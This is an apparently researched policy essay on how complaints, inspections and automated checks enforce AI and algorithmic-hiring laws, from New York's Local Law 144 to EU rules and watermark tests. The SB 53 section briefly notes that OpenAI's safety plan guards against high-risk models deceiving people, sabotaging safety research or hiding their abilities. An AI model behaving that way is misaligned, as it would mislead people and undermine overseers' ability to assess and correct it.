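New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that scores, ranks or classifies job candidates or employees seeking promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results on its website.

The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's "impact ratio" is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.5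 would comply with that law by publishing the figure.

At least ten business days before using the tool, employers must also notify candidates who live in the city and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, as Wright and colleagues point out in *Null Compliance* (2024).

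The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. The law gives applicants no new right to sue but leaves their existing rights intact. Their main recourse is therefore the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which takes complaints online. On its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department invites people to report an employer that used a tool without the required audit, published summary or notices.

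### Why a missing notice doesn't prove a breach

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to look for these documents as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit report | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
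| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both a notice and an audit report. Students often ran out of time after clicking through an average of 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit. Even when they thought they had found an audit report, they were right only 31% of the time, because large employers' websites also carry privacy notices, diversity reports and pay audits.

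The study doesn't show that 95% of these employers were breaking the law, because an employer may not use such software or may have sent its notices by email. The students would have missed emailed notices because they didn't submit applications.

The city's definition also makes it hard for applicants to know whether a tool is covered. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies buy the same program for ranking CVs. One gives the program's score 40% of the weight in its decision and no other factor more than 30%. The other gives the score 30% and the interview 40%. Only the first company needs an audit, but an applicant couldn't tell which company that was, even knowing that both used the program.

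Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are breaking the law. When the researchers contacted employers to check their findings, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

Some employers may be hiding bad results. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish the results. In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. This is consistent with employers publishing mainly favourable audits, but the audited tools may also have been fairly unbiased, or the auditors may have measured badly.

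An employer whose audit shows a poor result has a reason not to publish it. Publishing would give evidence to anyone suing the employer for discrimination, while withholding the audit risks a fine only if the city finds out.

A longer search had similar results. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report the researchers cite, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications. The gap between these percentages doesn't measure violations either, because such software doesn't necessarily decide who advances.

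The city kept no central collection of audits. Some employers and auditors overwrote old reports by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before Gerchick and colleagues had saved a proper copy, so they had to drop it from their data. An applicant who waited a few months to complain could lose the evidence in the same way.

### Two complaints in two years

The city had received no complaints under the law by September 2024, fourteen months after enforcement began, according to a spokesperson quoted in Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

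In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance blog RiskTemplate, puts the number of complaints in that period at two. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), in which lawyers summarise the review, describes the number only as "very few". That description and the city's own statements are consistent with a total of two.

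The Comptroller's staff also tested whether a complaint would get through. They phoned 311, the city's general service line, and said they wanted to complain about a hiring tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached the department. RiskTemplate reports that, of 12 calls, three went to the right place, eight went to the state labour department, and in one the caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

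Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the online instructions gave no explicit guidance on complaints about hiring tools, and that the city did not record most of the test calls as complaints about those tools.

Bad routing alone can't explain why so few people complained. If both real complaints came by phone and only a quarter of calls got through, about eight people tried to complain in two years. That quarter is based on only 12 calls, and the true share could be as low as 5.5%, but even that would imply only about 36 attempts. Most people who might have had grounds to complain evidently never called.

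At the lowest complaint rate Raval found in the fraud cases, 0.35 per 1,000 victims, two complaints would correspond to about 5,700 people screened unlawfully. A few large employers could easily receive that many applications. So either nearly all the employers covered by the law obeyed it, or job applicants were even less likely to complain than people who had lost $40 to a fraudulent company.

The second explanation is more plausible, given how little applicants can see. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who wrote a book about hiring algorithms, told Columbia News Service that job seekers are "none the wiser" when they are rejected or hear nothing.

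The two years ended in June 2025, before most of the chatbot-assisted rise in complaints that Europe's data protection authorities have reported. An applicant who asks a chatbot about a rejection today might learn that Local Law 144 exists, but the chatbot couldn't tell her whether the employer had used a covered tool.

### What the city missed

The department did review 32 employers itself, all of which had published bias audits, and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication.

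Several of the 17 problems may belong to one company, so the figure doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. It also can't be scaled up to the whole city, because the review covered only employers that had published something and left out those that had ignored the law completely.

Still, the gap between one and 17 suggests that more complaints alone would not have fixed the problem. A complaint about a defective audit would have gone to the same department that had overlooked most of the defects. DLA Piper reports that the department's staff had not used the formal workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. In her testimony, Mayuga said the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the previous city administration had given it no new resources for the job.

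Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it. The law's text supports the second reading, at least in part, because it lets the city's lawyers go to court over violations and doesn't require anyone to complain first. The review of the 32 companies also shows that the department could examine published documents on its own initiative, but it would need an employer's internal records to learn how much weight the employer gave a score.

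In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources were the reason it relied mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer filing instructions, staff training, proper tracking of complaints, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. But Timko and Schmidt list three things it declined to do:

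- research why it receives so few complaints
- set up procedures to find possible violations without complaints
- fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller had found, though it said it might review some of them

The city's view that most employers comply has some merit. Some stopped using the software because of the law. Michael Schulman, an employment lawyer, told Columbia News Service that employers had given up AI tools they previously used. Others may have reduced the weight of the software's score so that the law no longer applied to them. Employers in either group don't have to give anyone notice, so they shouldn't generate valid complaints.

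But the department can't infer compliance from a lack of complaints when three-quarters of test calls were misrouted and a typical applicant can't see the violation. It refused to study the low volume, which would have been the most direct way to find out whether people had nothing to report or didn't know that they did. Its limited resources are a better excuse for not inspecting employers than for not studying this question, because a modest survey of job applicants could begin to answer it.

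By November 2026 the department had more staff, a larger budget, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had previously run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decision-making as one of his early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The department has also proposed rules on AI chatbots. If it now finds many violations of Local Law 144 while complaints remain rare, it will seem much more likely that the earlier lack of complaints reflected underuse of the complaint system than compliance with the law.

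Other states are adopting similar duties. In Illinois, failing to notify employees about certain uses of AI has been a civil rights violation since January 2026, although the state has postponed the detailed rules on how to give notice. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 does not require a bias audit, as New York does, but requires a fuller notice. According to the Washington Legal Foundation paper, Connecticut employers will have to give the tool's trade name, its purpose, and the kinds of personal data it analyses and where they come from. This will help applicants who receive an incomplete notice see what is missing, but it won't help applicants who receive no notice.

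### A watchdog's allegation against OpenAI

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large AI companies to publish a plan for preventing catastrophic incidents, meaning those that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Companies largely choose what to put in the plan, but they must follow it and not make misleading statements about whether they have.

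The first prominent allegation came within weeks, after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as the company's first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in its safety plan. The plan calls for special safeguards against high-risk models deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026).

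OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It conceded that the plan's wording was ambiguous, but said the plan required the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had stated this interpretation in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It said its tests and its internal experts' judgement indicated that the model lacked such autonomy.

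Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release, and that the company couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy. An earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes for one.

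The state attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation. Violations can bring penalties of millions of dollars. Confidentiality protects a company from the kind of damage Ohio's public hearings did to accused candidates, because the state hasn't endorsed the accusation by announcing an inquiry. But a group that has put work into an allegation may not learn whether anyone is investigating it.

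The Midas Project made its allegation within about a week of the release, while New York went more than a year without a complaint. This is in large part because the group specialises in holding AI companies to their promises and could compare two documents that OpenAI had published itself, so it didn't have to uncover a hidden violation or be harmed by one. OpenAI had also publicly placed the model in the high-risk category, whereas a New York employer can decide privately that its software falls outside the law.

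However, part of New York's problem reappears in the argument about autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, whether the safeguards were compulsory depended on the model's autonomy, which the company assessed with its own tests and internal judgement. Outsiders could read the conclusion and challenge the reasoning, but they couldn't settle the matter. Even an expert group with a well-informed allegation may need a regulator to obtain the evidence.

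This case is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary consumers will complain. It is more relevant to rules that make developers publish documents, such as the EU's requirement for training-data summaries, where a few specialists can check the most important companies. Those specialists will probably pay far more attention to OpenAI than to an obscure developer with the same legal duties.

### Texas and the right to ask questions

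The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires government agencies to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system, and health care providers to disclose the use of AI in treatment. It also forbids certain practices, including developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and the office must maintain an online portal for consumer complaints. A complaint through the portal allows the attorney general to issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information. The company may have to describe the system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs and known limitations, and how the company monitors it. An outsider would need these facts to judge most suspected violations, so a complaint can be useful without proving much.

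The Act defines a consumer as a Texas resident acting for themselves or their household, and excludes anyone acting in a commercial or employment context. A job applicant who suspects that software rejected her because of her race is therefore not a consumer under the Act, even though its ban on intentional discrimination could cover the software. Job applicants in New York, by contrast, had the right to complain but rarely did.

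The same definition offers some protection against abuse, because a company can't file a consumer complaint against a competitor. But it could ask an employee or a friend to complain as a private individual, and the attorney general might not discover the connection.

If the attorney general finds a violation, the company gets 60 days to correct it. The company avoids a penalty if it does so and confirms in writing what it has changed. Otherwise, it must pay between $10,000 and $12,000 for each violation it could have corrected.

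This chance to correct mistakes gives people less reason to file false or trivial complaints, since even a valid one may do the target little harm. But it also weakens the incentive to comply before anyone complains. A clinic that has never told patients about its diagnostic software could wait for a letter from the attorney general, add the disclosure within 60 days and pay nothing.

The rule works better for violations that consumers can see. Someone who chats with a state agency's assistant and later learns it was a machine knows which agency to name and roughly what happened. She would get no compensation, but her complaint could lead the agency to add a notice for everybody else.

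### The first months of Article 50

Europe's labelling duties are much newer. As of early December 2026, people have had four months to complain about most violations of Article 50, and only a few days to complain about older generators that don't mark their output.

Four months is too short a time to conclude much from a lack of complaints. New York averaged one a year. If complaints arrived independently at that rate, four months would pass without any about 72% of the time. New York's rate doesn't predict Europe's, because Europe is far larger and a viral deepfake could produce hundreds of complaints in a day. But it does show how long a complaint system can receive few complaints without anyone learning whether companies are obeying the law.

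European complainants may also have more trouble finding the right office than New Yorkers did. New Yorkers only had to call 311, and the city's operators still usually chose the wrong agency. Europeans have to choose between the AI Office and a national authority themselves. Where a country has not named an authority, or has not told the public which one it is, low complaint numbers will be almost useless for judging compliance.

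Complaint counts will be easier to interpret if someone also tests whether complaints reach the right office. The Comptroller exposed New York's routing problem with 12 phone calls, and a similar test in each member state would need no new legal powers.

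## Design fixes for abuse and overload

Data protection authorities, ombudsmen and large platforms need protection from complainants, unlike an office that receives two complaints in two years. Lawmakers have given these bodies several ways to keep out bad complaints or deal with them faster. Most of these measures make complaining harder, slower or riskier for somebody, so they can also stop people from making valid complaints.

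### Suspensions and priority on platforms

The DMCA's penalty for false notices applies only if a victim sues. Under Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the platform itself must warn people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices and, if they continue, stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. It must consider how many unfounded notices the sender submitted, what share of the sender's notices were unfounded, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the sender intended.

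Judging senders by the share of their notices that are hopeless protects careful senders who send many. A group that sent 1,000 notices, 20 of them hopeless, has a much better record than a person who sent only 20, all hopeless. The rule would probably have stopped the Swedish woman who sent Google nearly a million takedown requests. It does little about a single false notice three days before an election, or about a sender who keeps opening new accounts. A suspension also blocks valid notices. The Swedish woman considered some of the posts she reported threatening, and if she were suspended, she couldn't report a real threat.

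Article 22 requires platforms to deal first with notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator has approved for their expertise, independence from platforms and accuracy. Platforms still have to judge these notices, and the regulator can withdraw the status from a flagger that makes too many mistakes.

The copyright audit suggests that expertise is only a partial safeguard. Reviewers doubted more than a quarter of the requests even in the sample that came mostly from professionals. Trusted flaggers may be more careful because, unlike those professionals, they have an official approval to lose.

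Giving some reports priority makes the others wait longer. If an office can examine 1,000 of the 1,450 reports it receives, and approved groups send 600, it can examine only 400 of the other 850. People whom no organisation represents lose the most. An AI authority that copied the idea could give the same priority, without requiring accreditation, to anyone who appears in a suspected deepfake, since that person knows whether they said what it shows them saying.

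### Outside dispute bodies

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act lets users appeal to the platform itself, and Article 21 lets them take the dispute to an independent body. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that people can also contest a platform's rejection of their notices. The system can therefore correct a platform that wrongly did nothing as well as one that removed too much.

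Most corrections to moderation decisions come from appeals to the platforms themselves. Users contested 165 million decisions in two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*). Outside bodies examined just over 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025 (Agence Europe, *In Europe DSA has been used past 2 years to challenge 50*). In the same six months, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms of service, so the reversals are weak evidence of how many legal notices were false.

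One of the outside bodies has since grown quickly. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes in that year, of which 12,400 were eligible. These are its decisions:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Centre reviewed the content and overruled the platform | 1,714 |
| Centre reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 |
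| Platform sent no content, so the user won by default | 7,378 |

The centre overruled platforms in 59% of the cases it could review. People contest the decisions they think are wrong, so this figure isn't the platforms' general error rate. It also depends heavily on one kind of dispute, since 1,006 of the 1,714 cases concerned alleged hate speech that a platform had left up.

The default decisions are a bigger problem. A platform that withholds the content loses by default, but it can ignore the decision because the centre's rulings aren't binding. Of more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts, the centre received the content and made a decision in fewer than 150. Some platforms say they can't find the material. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues also identify platform participation and information-sharing as constraints, though some of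 them work for another dispute body.

In the laboratory takedown game, the outside body always saw the evidence, and a platform that lost had to restore the content and pay. Real disputes lack both features, so they probably correct fewer mistakes. They also take 65 days on average, which is too long for a candidate whose video disappears before an election.

The dispute bodies must be free for users or charge a nominal fee, as the centre's chief executive points out in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026). That keeps them open to people without money but leaves little to discourage weak disputes. The centre is also limited to applying the platform's own policies, so a viewer could dispute a missing AI label only if the platform itself required one.

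### Fees for paid representatives

The UK Financial Ombudsman charges claims firms and lawyers but not consumers who come to it directly. In 2025/26, after ten free cases, a representative paid £250 for each case and got £175 back if the ombudsman upheld it, so a successful case cost £75. A firm that won a quarter of its cases would pay an average of about £206 per charged case, while one that won 60% would pay £145.

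After the fee began, represented cases became much rarer and succeeded more often. Only 43 firms had to pay, while 443 others stayed within the free allowance. The Financial Ombudsman Service concludes that the fee is working and that the evidence does not suggest a loss of access to justice. Consumers brought almost 22,000 more cases themselves, and in the ombudsman's surveys the share of users from lower social grades rose from 41% to 49%.

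That conclusion may be too optimistic. Represented cases fell by about 78,000, and direct cases replaced less than 30% of them, even if every extra direct case came from someone who would otherwise have hired a firm. Many of the missing cases were no loss, since representatives abandoned or withdrew almost 27,000 fewer cases. But at the published uphold rates, successful represented cases fell from roughly 21,000 to about 2,600. Successful direct cases didn't make up the difference, because the uphold rate for direct cases also fell.

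These estimates are rough, partly because the ombudsman hadn't yet closed many of the newer cases. Still, representatives told the ombudsman that they often dropped lower-value cases because they risked losing the fee. We can't settle this from the surveys, because their figures on social grade describe people who did complain. Since April 2026, most representatives have paid only when a case closes, which helps their cash flow but doesn't reduce the risk of losing.

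A similar fee could deter a firm that reported undisclosed hiring software hundreds of times to force settlements, but it would have no effect on someone who writes a complaint with a chatbot. Unless the law exempted campaign groups, the fee could also shut them out, because they receive no share of anyone's compensation to cover it.

### Contacting the company first

The CFPB sends people with a credit-report error to the credit bureau first. The EU has rejected a general rule like this for cross-border data protection complaints. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025), people need not contact the company first unless the complaint concerns a right they exercise by request, such as access to their data. The exception makes sense because a company must receive a request before it can fail to answer it.

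The same distinction would work for AI transparency rules. A person exercises the AI Act's right to an explanation by asking for one, so an authority could reasonably expect her to have asked before complaining. The duties to label deepfakes and disclose chatbots apply whether or not anyone asks.

In simple cases, an authority could recommend contacting the company first without making this a condition for filing a complaint. A message to a shop may be the quickest way to fix a problem with its chatbot. But a campaign that receives a warning could delete its deepfake before an inspector saves a copy, and viewers often can't tell who made a video. A requirement would also force a rejected job applicant to reveal herself to an employer she may want to apply to again.

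### Refusing excessive complaints

The GDPR lets an authority refuse a manifestly unfounded or excessive complaint, or charge a reasonable fee for it. Austria's authority used this power in April 2020 against a man who had sent it 77 similar complaints about different companies in about 20 months. He had also phoned regularly to add facts and make further requests.

The complainant challenged the refusal, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2025), case C-416/23, the court held that the number of complaints cannot by itself make them excessive. If 77 companies ignore someone's requests for his data, he has grounds for 77 complaints. To treat complaints as excessive, the authority must prove an abusive intention, for example that the person complained about many companies he had no connection with in order to paralyse the office.

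The court also rejected the argument that one person's complaints take staff away from everyone else's. Governments must give authorities enough resources to process all complaints, and more if complaints increase. This is a principled answer to overload, but an authority can't carry it out by itself. An authority that proves abuse may either charge a fee or refuse to act on the complaint, but it must give reasons and keep the measure proportionate.

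The CJEU decided in *Brillen Rottler* (C-526/24) that a single request can be abusive too. According to its *A request for access to one's own personal data may be considered* (2026), a man in Austria signed up for a German optician's newsletter and asked for his data 13 days later. The optician refused, citing reports that he systematically did this to many companies and then claimed compensation. He demanded at least €1,000.

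The court held that a company may refuse even a first request if it proves that the person made the request to create an artificial claim for compensation, not to check how the company uses the data. A public record of the person making many requests followed by claims can count as evidence. The court left the German judge to decide whether this man had acted abusively. It also held that claimants must prove real damage and get nothing if their own conduct was the main cause of the damage.

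Whether a complaint or request is abusive depends on the person's purpose, so 77 complaints may be legitimate while a single request may not be. Whoever refuses has to prove the abuse. This test would treat someone who looks for missing AI notices only to demand money as abusive, but not a researcher who reports just as many. It could still hurt honest claimants, because a company can refuse by alleging abuse and leave the person to contest the refusal. The EU's pending proposals to amend the GDPR would let companies refuse abusive access requests, according to a speaker at a conference reported by the Law Society of Ireland.

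None of this helps much against a surge in which thousands of people each send one chatbot-written complaint, because no individual has filed excessively. An authority can reject manifestly unfounded complaints, but only after reading them, and a reasoned refusal may take longer to write than a short reply.

### Deadlines and early settlement

Regulation 2025/2518 also sets time limits for cross-border GDPR complaints:

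| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| First authority rejects an incomplete complaint | 2 weeks |
| First authority forwards a complete one | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority confirms that it is in charge | 6 weeks after receiving it |
| Lead authority submits a draft decision | 15 months, plus up to 12 in complex cases |

eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* gives a 12-month limit for straightforward cases. The regulation applies from 2 April 2027, and its deadlines for draft decisions cover only complaints filed after that date, so they don't apply to the complaints from 2018 to 2020 that were still open in Ireland. If the woman in Vienna complained about a social network on 5 April 2027, she could expect a draft by late September 2028, or a year later if the authority used the full extension.

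An authority that misses a deadline can still issue a valid decision. But under the adopted text, published by the Council of the European Union, courts are to consider missed deadlines when they judge whether an authority has handled a complaint. If the lead authority misses even the extended deadline, another authority that has already called for action can take temporary measures in its own country.

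The regulation also allows early settlement of complaints about individual rights, such as access or deletion. The authority must have evidence that the violation has ended. It then tells the complainant, who has four weeks to object. If she doesn't, the authority can treat the matter as resolved without a full investigation.

Early settlement should clear many simple cases, but it treats silence as consent, so someone who misses the letter or doesn't understand it loses her complaint. EDRi's *A missed opportunity for enforcement* welcomes the new overall time frame but criticises early settlement for weak procedural guarantees and weak transparency. An authority may still investigate the company for a systematic failure, but it doesn't have to. Under AI transparency rules, early settlement would suit a complaint about a chatbot that now identifies itself, but it would be a poor remedy for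 a campaign deepfake labelled the day after the election, too late to inform voters.

### Complaints that organisations lead

One complaint from an organisation can replace hundreds from people with the same grievance. The UK's Enterprise Act 2002 lets designated consumer bodies make a "super-complaint" about a feature of a market that seems to harm consumers significantly. The competition authority must publish a reply within 90 days, explaining what it will do, if anything, and why. In September 2018, the charity Citizens Advice used this procedure to challenge the higher prices that loyal customers paid for services such as insurance and mobile phones, and it received a reply before the end of the year.

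A super-complaint could suit AI hiring software particularly well. A designated body could present evidence that a whole industry fails to notify applicants, without having to find an applicant who can prove that software rejected her. The authority may decline to act, but it must do so publicly. The drawback is that super-complaints don't help people whose problem no designated body chooses to take up.

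Under EU data protection law, a group can represent someone whose data a company has used. It can complain without such a person only where national law allows it, which Austria and Belgium don't. From 2021, the privacy group noyb filed hundreds of complaints about websites' cookie banners, using software to scan sites and help prepare the paperwork. In one complaint, about the Flemish broadcaster VRT, the complainant was a trainee at noyb when the project began, according to Belgium's data protection authority (Belgian DPA, 2026).

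The Belgian authority wanted to dismiss the complaint as an abuse. It argued that noyb had picked the targets and then found people to complain about them, which let it get around having no right to complain in its own name. A Brussels court had already found abuse in a similar noyb case. Austria's authority, which had first received the complaint, objected.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) settled the dispute in its *Binding Decision 1/2026*. To prove abuse, an authority must show both that a complaint defeats the purpose of the rule it relies on, despite formally complying with it, and that the complainant meant to gain an advantage by artificially creating the conditions for it. The board found neither, because the trainee had instructed a group to complain on their behalf, in line with the law's purpose, and nobody had shown that they or noyb wanted compensation. The board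 saw no concrete evidence that noyb had put its own interests before the trainee's. It also noted that proving a fault in a cookie banner takes screenshots and log files made during the visit, and that some people need technical help to produce them.

McCann FitzGerald, a law firm that advises businesses, warns in *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* that any activist group can now copy this method on a large scale. The firm is right that authorities will find such complaints hard to dismiss. But a batch that raises one legal question and includes its evidence should take less work per complaint than the same number of chatbot letters. Europe's authorities set up a joint task force for the cookie complaints, and no other authority had treated them as abuse.

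The dispute also shows how screening for abuse can delay a case. noyb filed the complaint in August 2021, and the Belgian authority agreed to start examining whether VRT had broken the law in July 2026.

This argument doesn't arise under the AI Act, because Article 85 lets any organisation complain in its own name. A group could test 500 companies' chatbots and report all the failures in one document, without recruiting any customers.

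### Discretion with published reasons

Regulation 2025/2518 keeps the GDPR's duty to handle complaints by requiring that every cross-border complaint lead to a decision that a court can review. Article 85 of the AI Act instead lets an authority choose which complaints to pursue. If only 7% of 1,450 complaints are valid, an authority that picks the most serious and best-documented ones will do more good than one that takes them in order, though outsiders can mistake this selection for inaction.

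Publishing reasons would make the difference visible with little extra work. An authority could report how many complaints it received on each subject, how many it examined and why it set the rest aside. It wouldn't need to write to each complainant, because one paragraph could explain, for example, that it closed 340 complaints about a satirical video because the video carried a clear label.

Court review is harder to add. If every complainant could have a judge reconsider the whole case, the authority would in effect be back under a duty to handle every complaint. Courts could instead check only whether the authority considered the complaint and gave an honest, relevant reason for its decision. They could then catch an authority that ignored a whole category of complaints, while still letting it prioritise an election deepfake over an unlabelled advertisement.

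Giving complainants reasons for a dismissal and a right to sue may not be enough. In 2025, the Belgian authority dismissed 16 other cookie complaints from noyb's project, partly for the reasons it gave in the VRT case. It published an explanation, and nobody appealed. The European board rejected similar reasoning a year later, but only because the Austrian authority had objected in a case it shared. Complainants with little at stake rarely go to court, so an office with staff and a mandate, such as the State Comptroller in New York, should also check a sample of the closed files.

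### Sorting complaints with AI

An overloaded authority could use AI to find duplicates, group complaints about the same video and forward those meant for another office. Mistakes in these tasks are usually easy to reverse. It is riskier to let the software decide which complaints deserve a human reader.

Suppose 100 of 1,450 complaints are valid, and a program sets aside 90% of the weak ones and 10% of the valid ones. Staff would receive 225 files instead of 1,450, and 40% of them would be valid instead of 7%. But the 1,225 rejected files would include ten valid complaints. Under Article 85, the authority need not tell those ten complainants anything, so they might never protest. If staff checked 200 rejected files at random, they would find only one or two of the ten on average.

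The authority would also need to know whose complaints the program rejects. If the program learned to rank well-organised writing higher, it would favour people who use chatbots to write over those who describe a real violation badly in their second language. Staff could test for this by giving the program polished and clumsy versions of the same facts before it sorts real complaints.

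## Ways to find violations nobody reports

Sorting software can only rank complaints an agency has already received. To find violations that no one has complained about, the agency has to look for them itself or rely on insiders, researchers and private litigants.

### Inspections

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, so their choice of which to inspect matters a great deal. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied an OSHA programme for dangerous workplaces that picked some of its inspections at random. This let them compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that inspectors did not visit. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

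They then used machine learning to predict how many injuries each workplace would have and how many of them an inspection would prevent. For example, a foundry might have 30 predicted injuries, of which an inspection would prevent one, while a warehouse might have 20, of which an inspection would prevent four. With the same number of inspections, OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. OSHA tends to rely on past injury records instead, which may not show where the danger is now.

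*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) estimates that the new rules could have led to up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade, though OSHA didn't try them in practice. The data came from 28 states and covered tens of thousands of workplaces that OSHA already considered dangerous.

Regulators take a risk when they choose inspection targets using records that companies supply themselves. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that choosing workplaces by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that obey the law and misses dangerous firms that underreport their injuries. An AI authority that chose its targets by counting complaints would make a similar mistake.

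Some inspections should therefore be random. Suppose an authority draws 200 employers at random from a business register, demands their records, and finds that 30 use hiring software without telling applicants. The violation rate across the register is then about 15%, give or take five percentage points. If it finds no violations, the true rate is probably below 1.5%. No number of complaints could establish either figure. New York City's department declined to set up procedures for finding violations without complaints, so it still can't tell whether it received only two complaints because employers comply or because violations go unreported.

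Random inspections also provide data that can help target later inspections better. A new AI authority has nothing like OSHA's injury records, and a model trained only on companies that people complained about would predict little about the rest. But many random inspections will find nothing wrong.

### Automated checks of AI-made content

Article 50 requires machine-readable marks, so an agency can test image generators without waiting for a complaint. The mark may be metadata, which is text stored in the file with the picture. C2PA, an industry standard, adds a cryptographic signature so that software can detect tampering. A watermark changes the pixels in a pattern too subtle to see. With a fingerprint, the provider stores a code calculated from the picture and later compares other pictures with it.

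Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 popular image generators in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. They generated at least two pictures with each, one of "a PhD student" and one an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They saved the pictures as a user would, inspected the metadata and ran the available detectors.

| Result | Generators, out of 50 |
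|---|---|
| Machine-readable mark on at least some pictures | 19 |
| Visible mark on the picture | 9 |
| Visible mark that users couldn't switch off or pay to remove | 4 |

None of this was illegal at the time, because the test took place more than a year before the duties began. The researchers may also have missed watermarks that companies keep secret. But the test shows that an agency could check the best-known tools cheaply, and the researchers have published their software.

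It also shows where such checks fail. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their pictures, compared with two of the ten tools hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs supply watermarking software with some of their open models, but many apps built on those models produced pictures with no detectable watermark. Someone who runs an open model at home can leave out the mark, and a survey of popular generators would not reach that person.

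Marks can also disappear after a picture leaves the generator. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to four social media platforms in September 2026. Fifteen carried machine-readable marks, but the platforms labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads. When the researchers downloaded the files again, most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could read.

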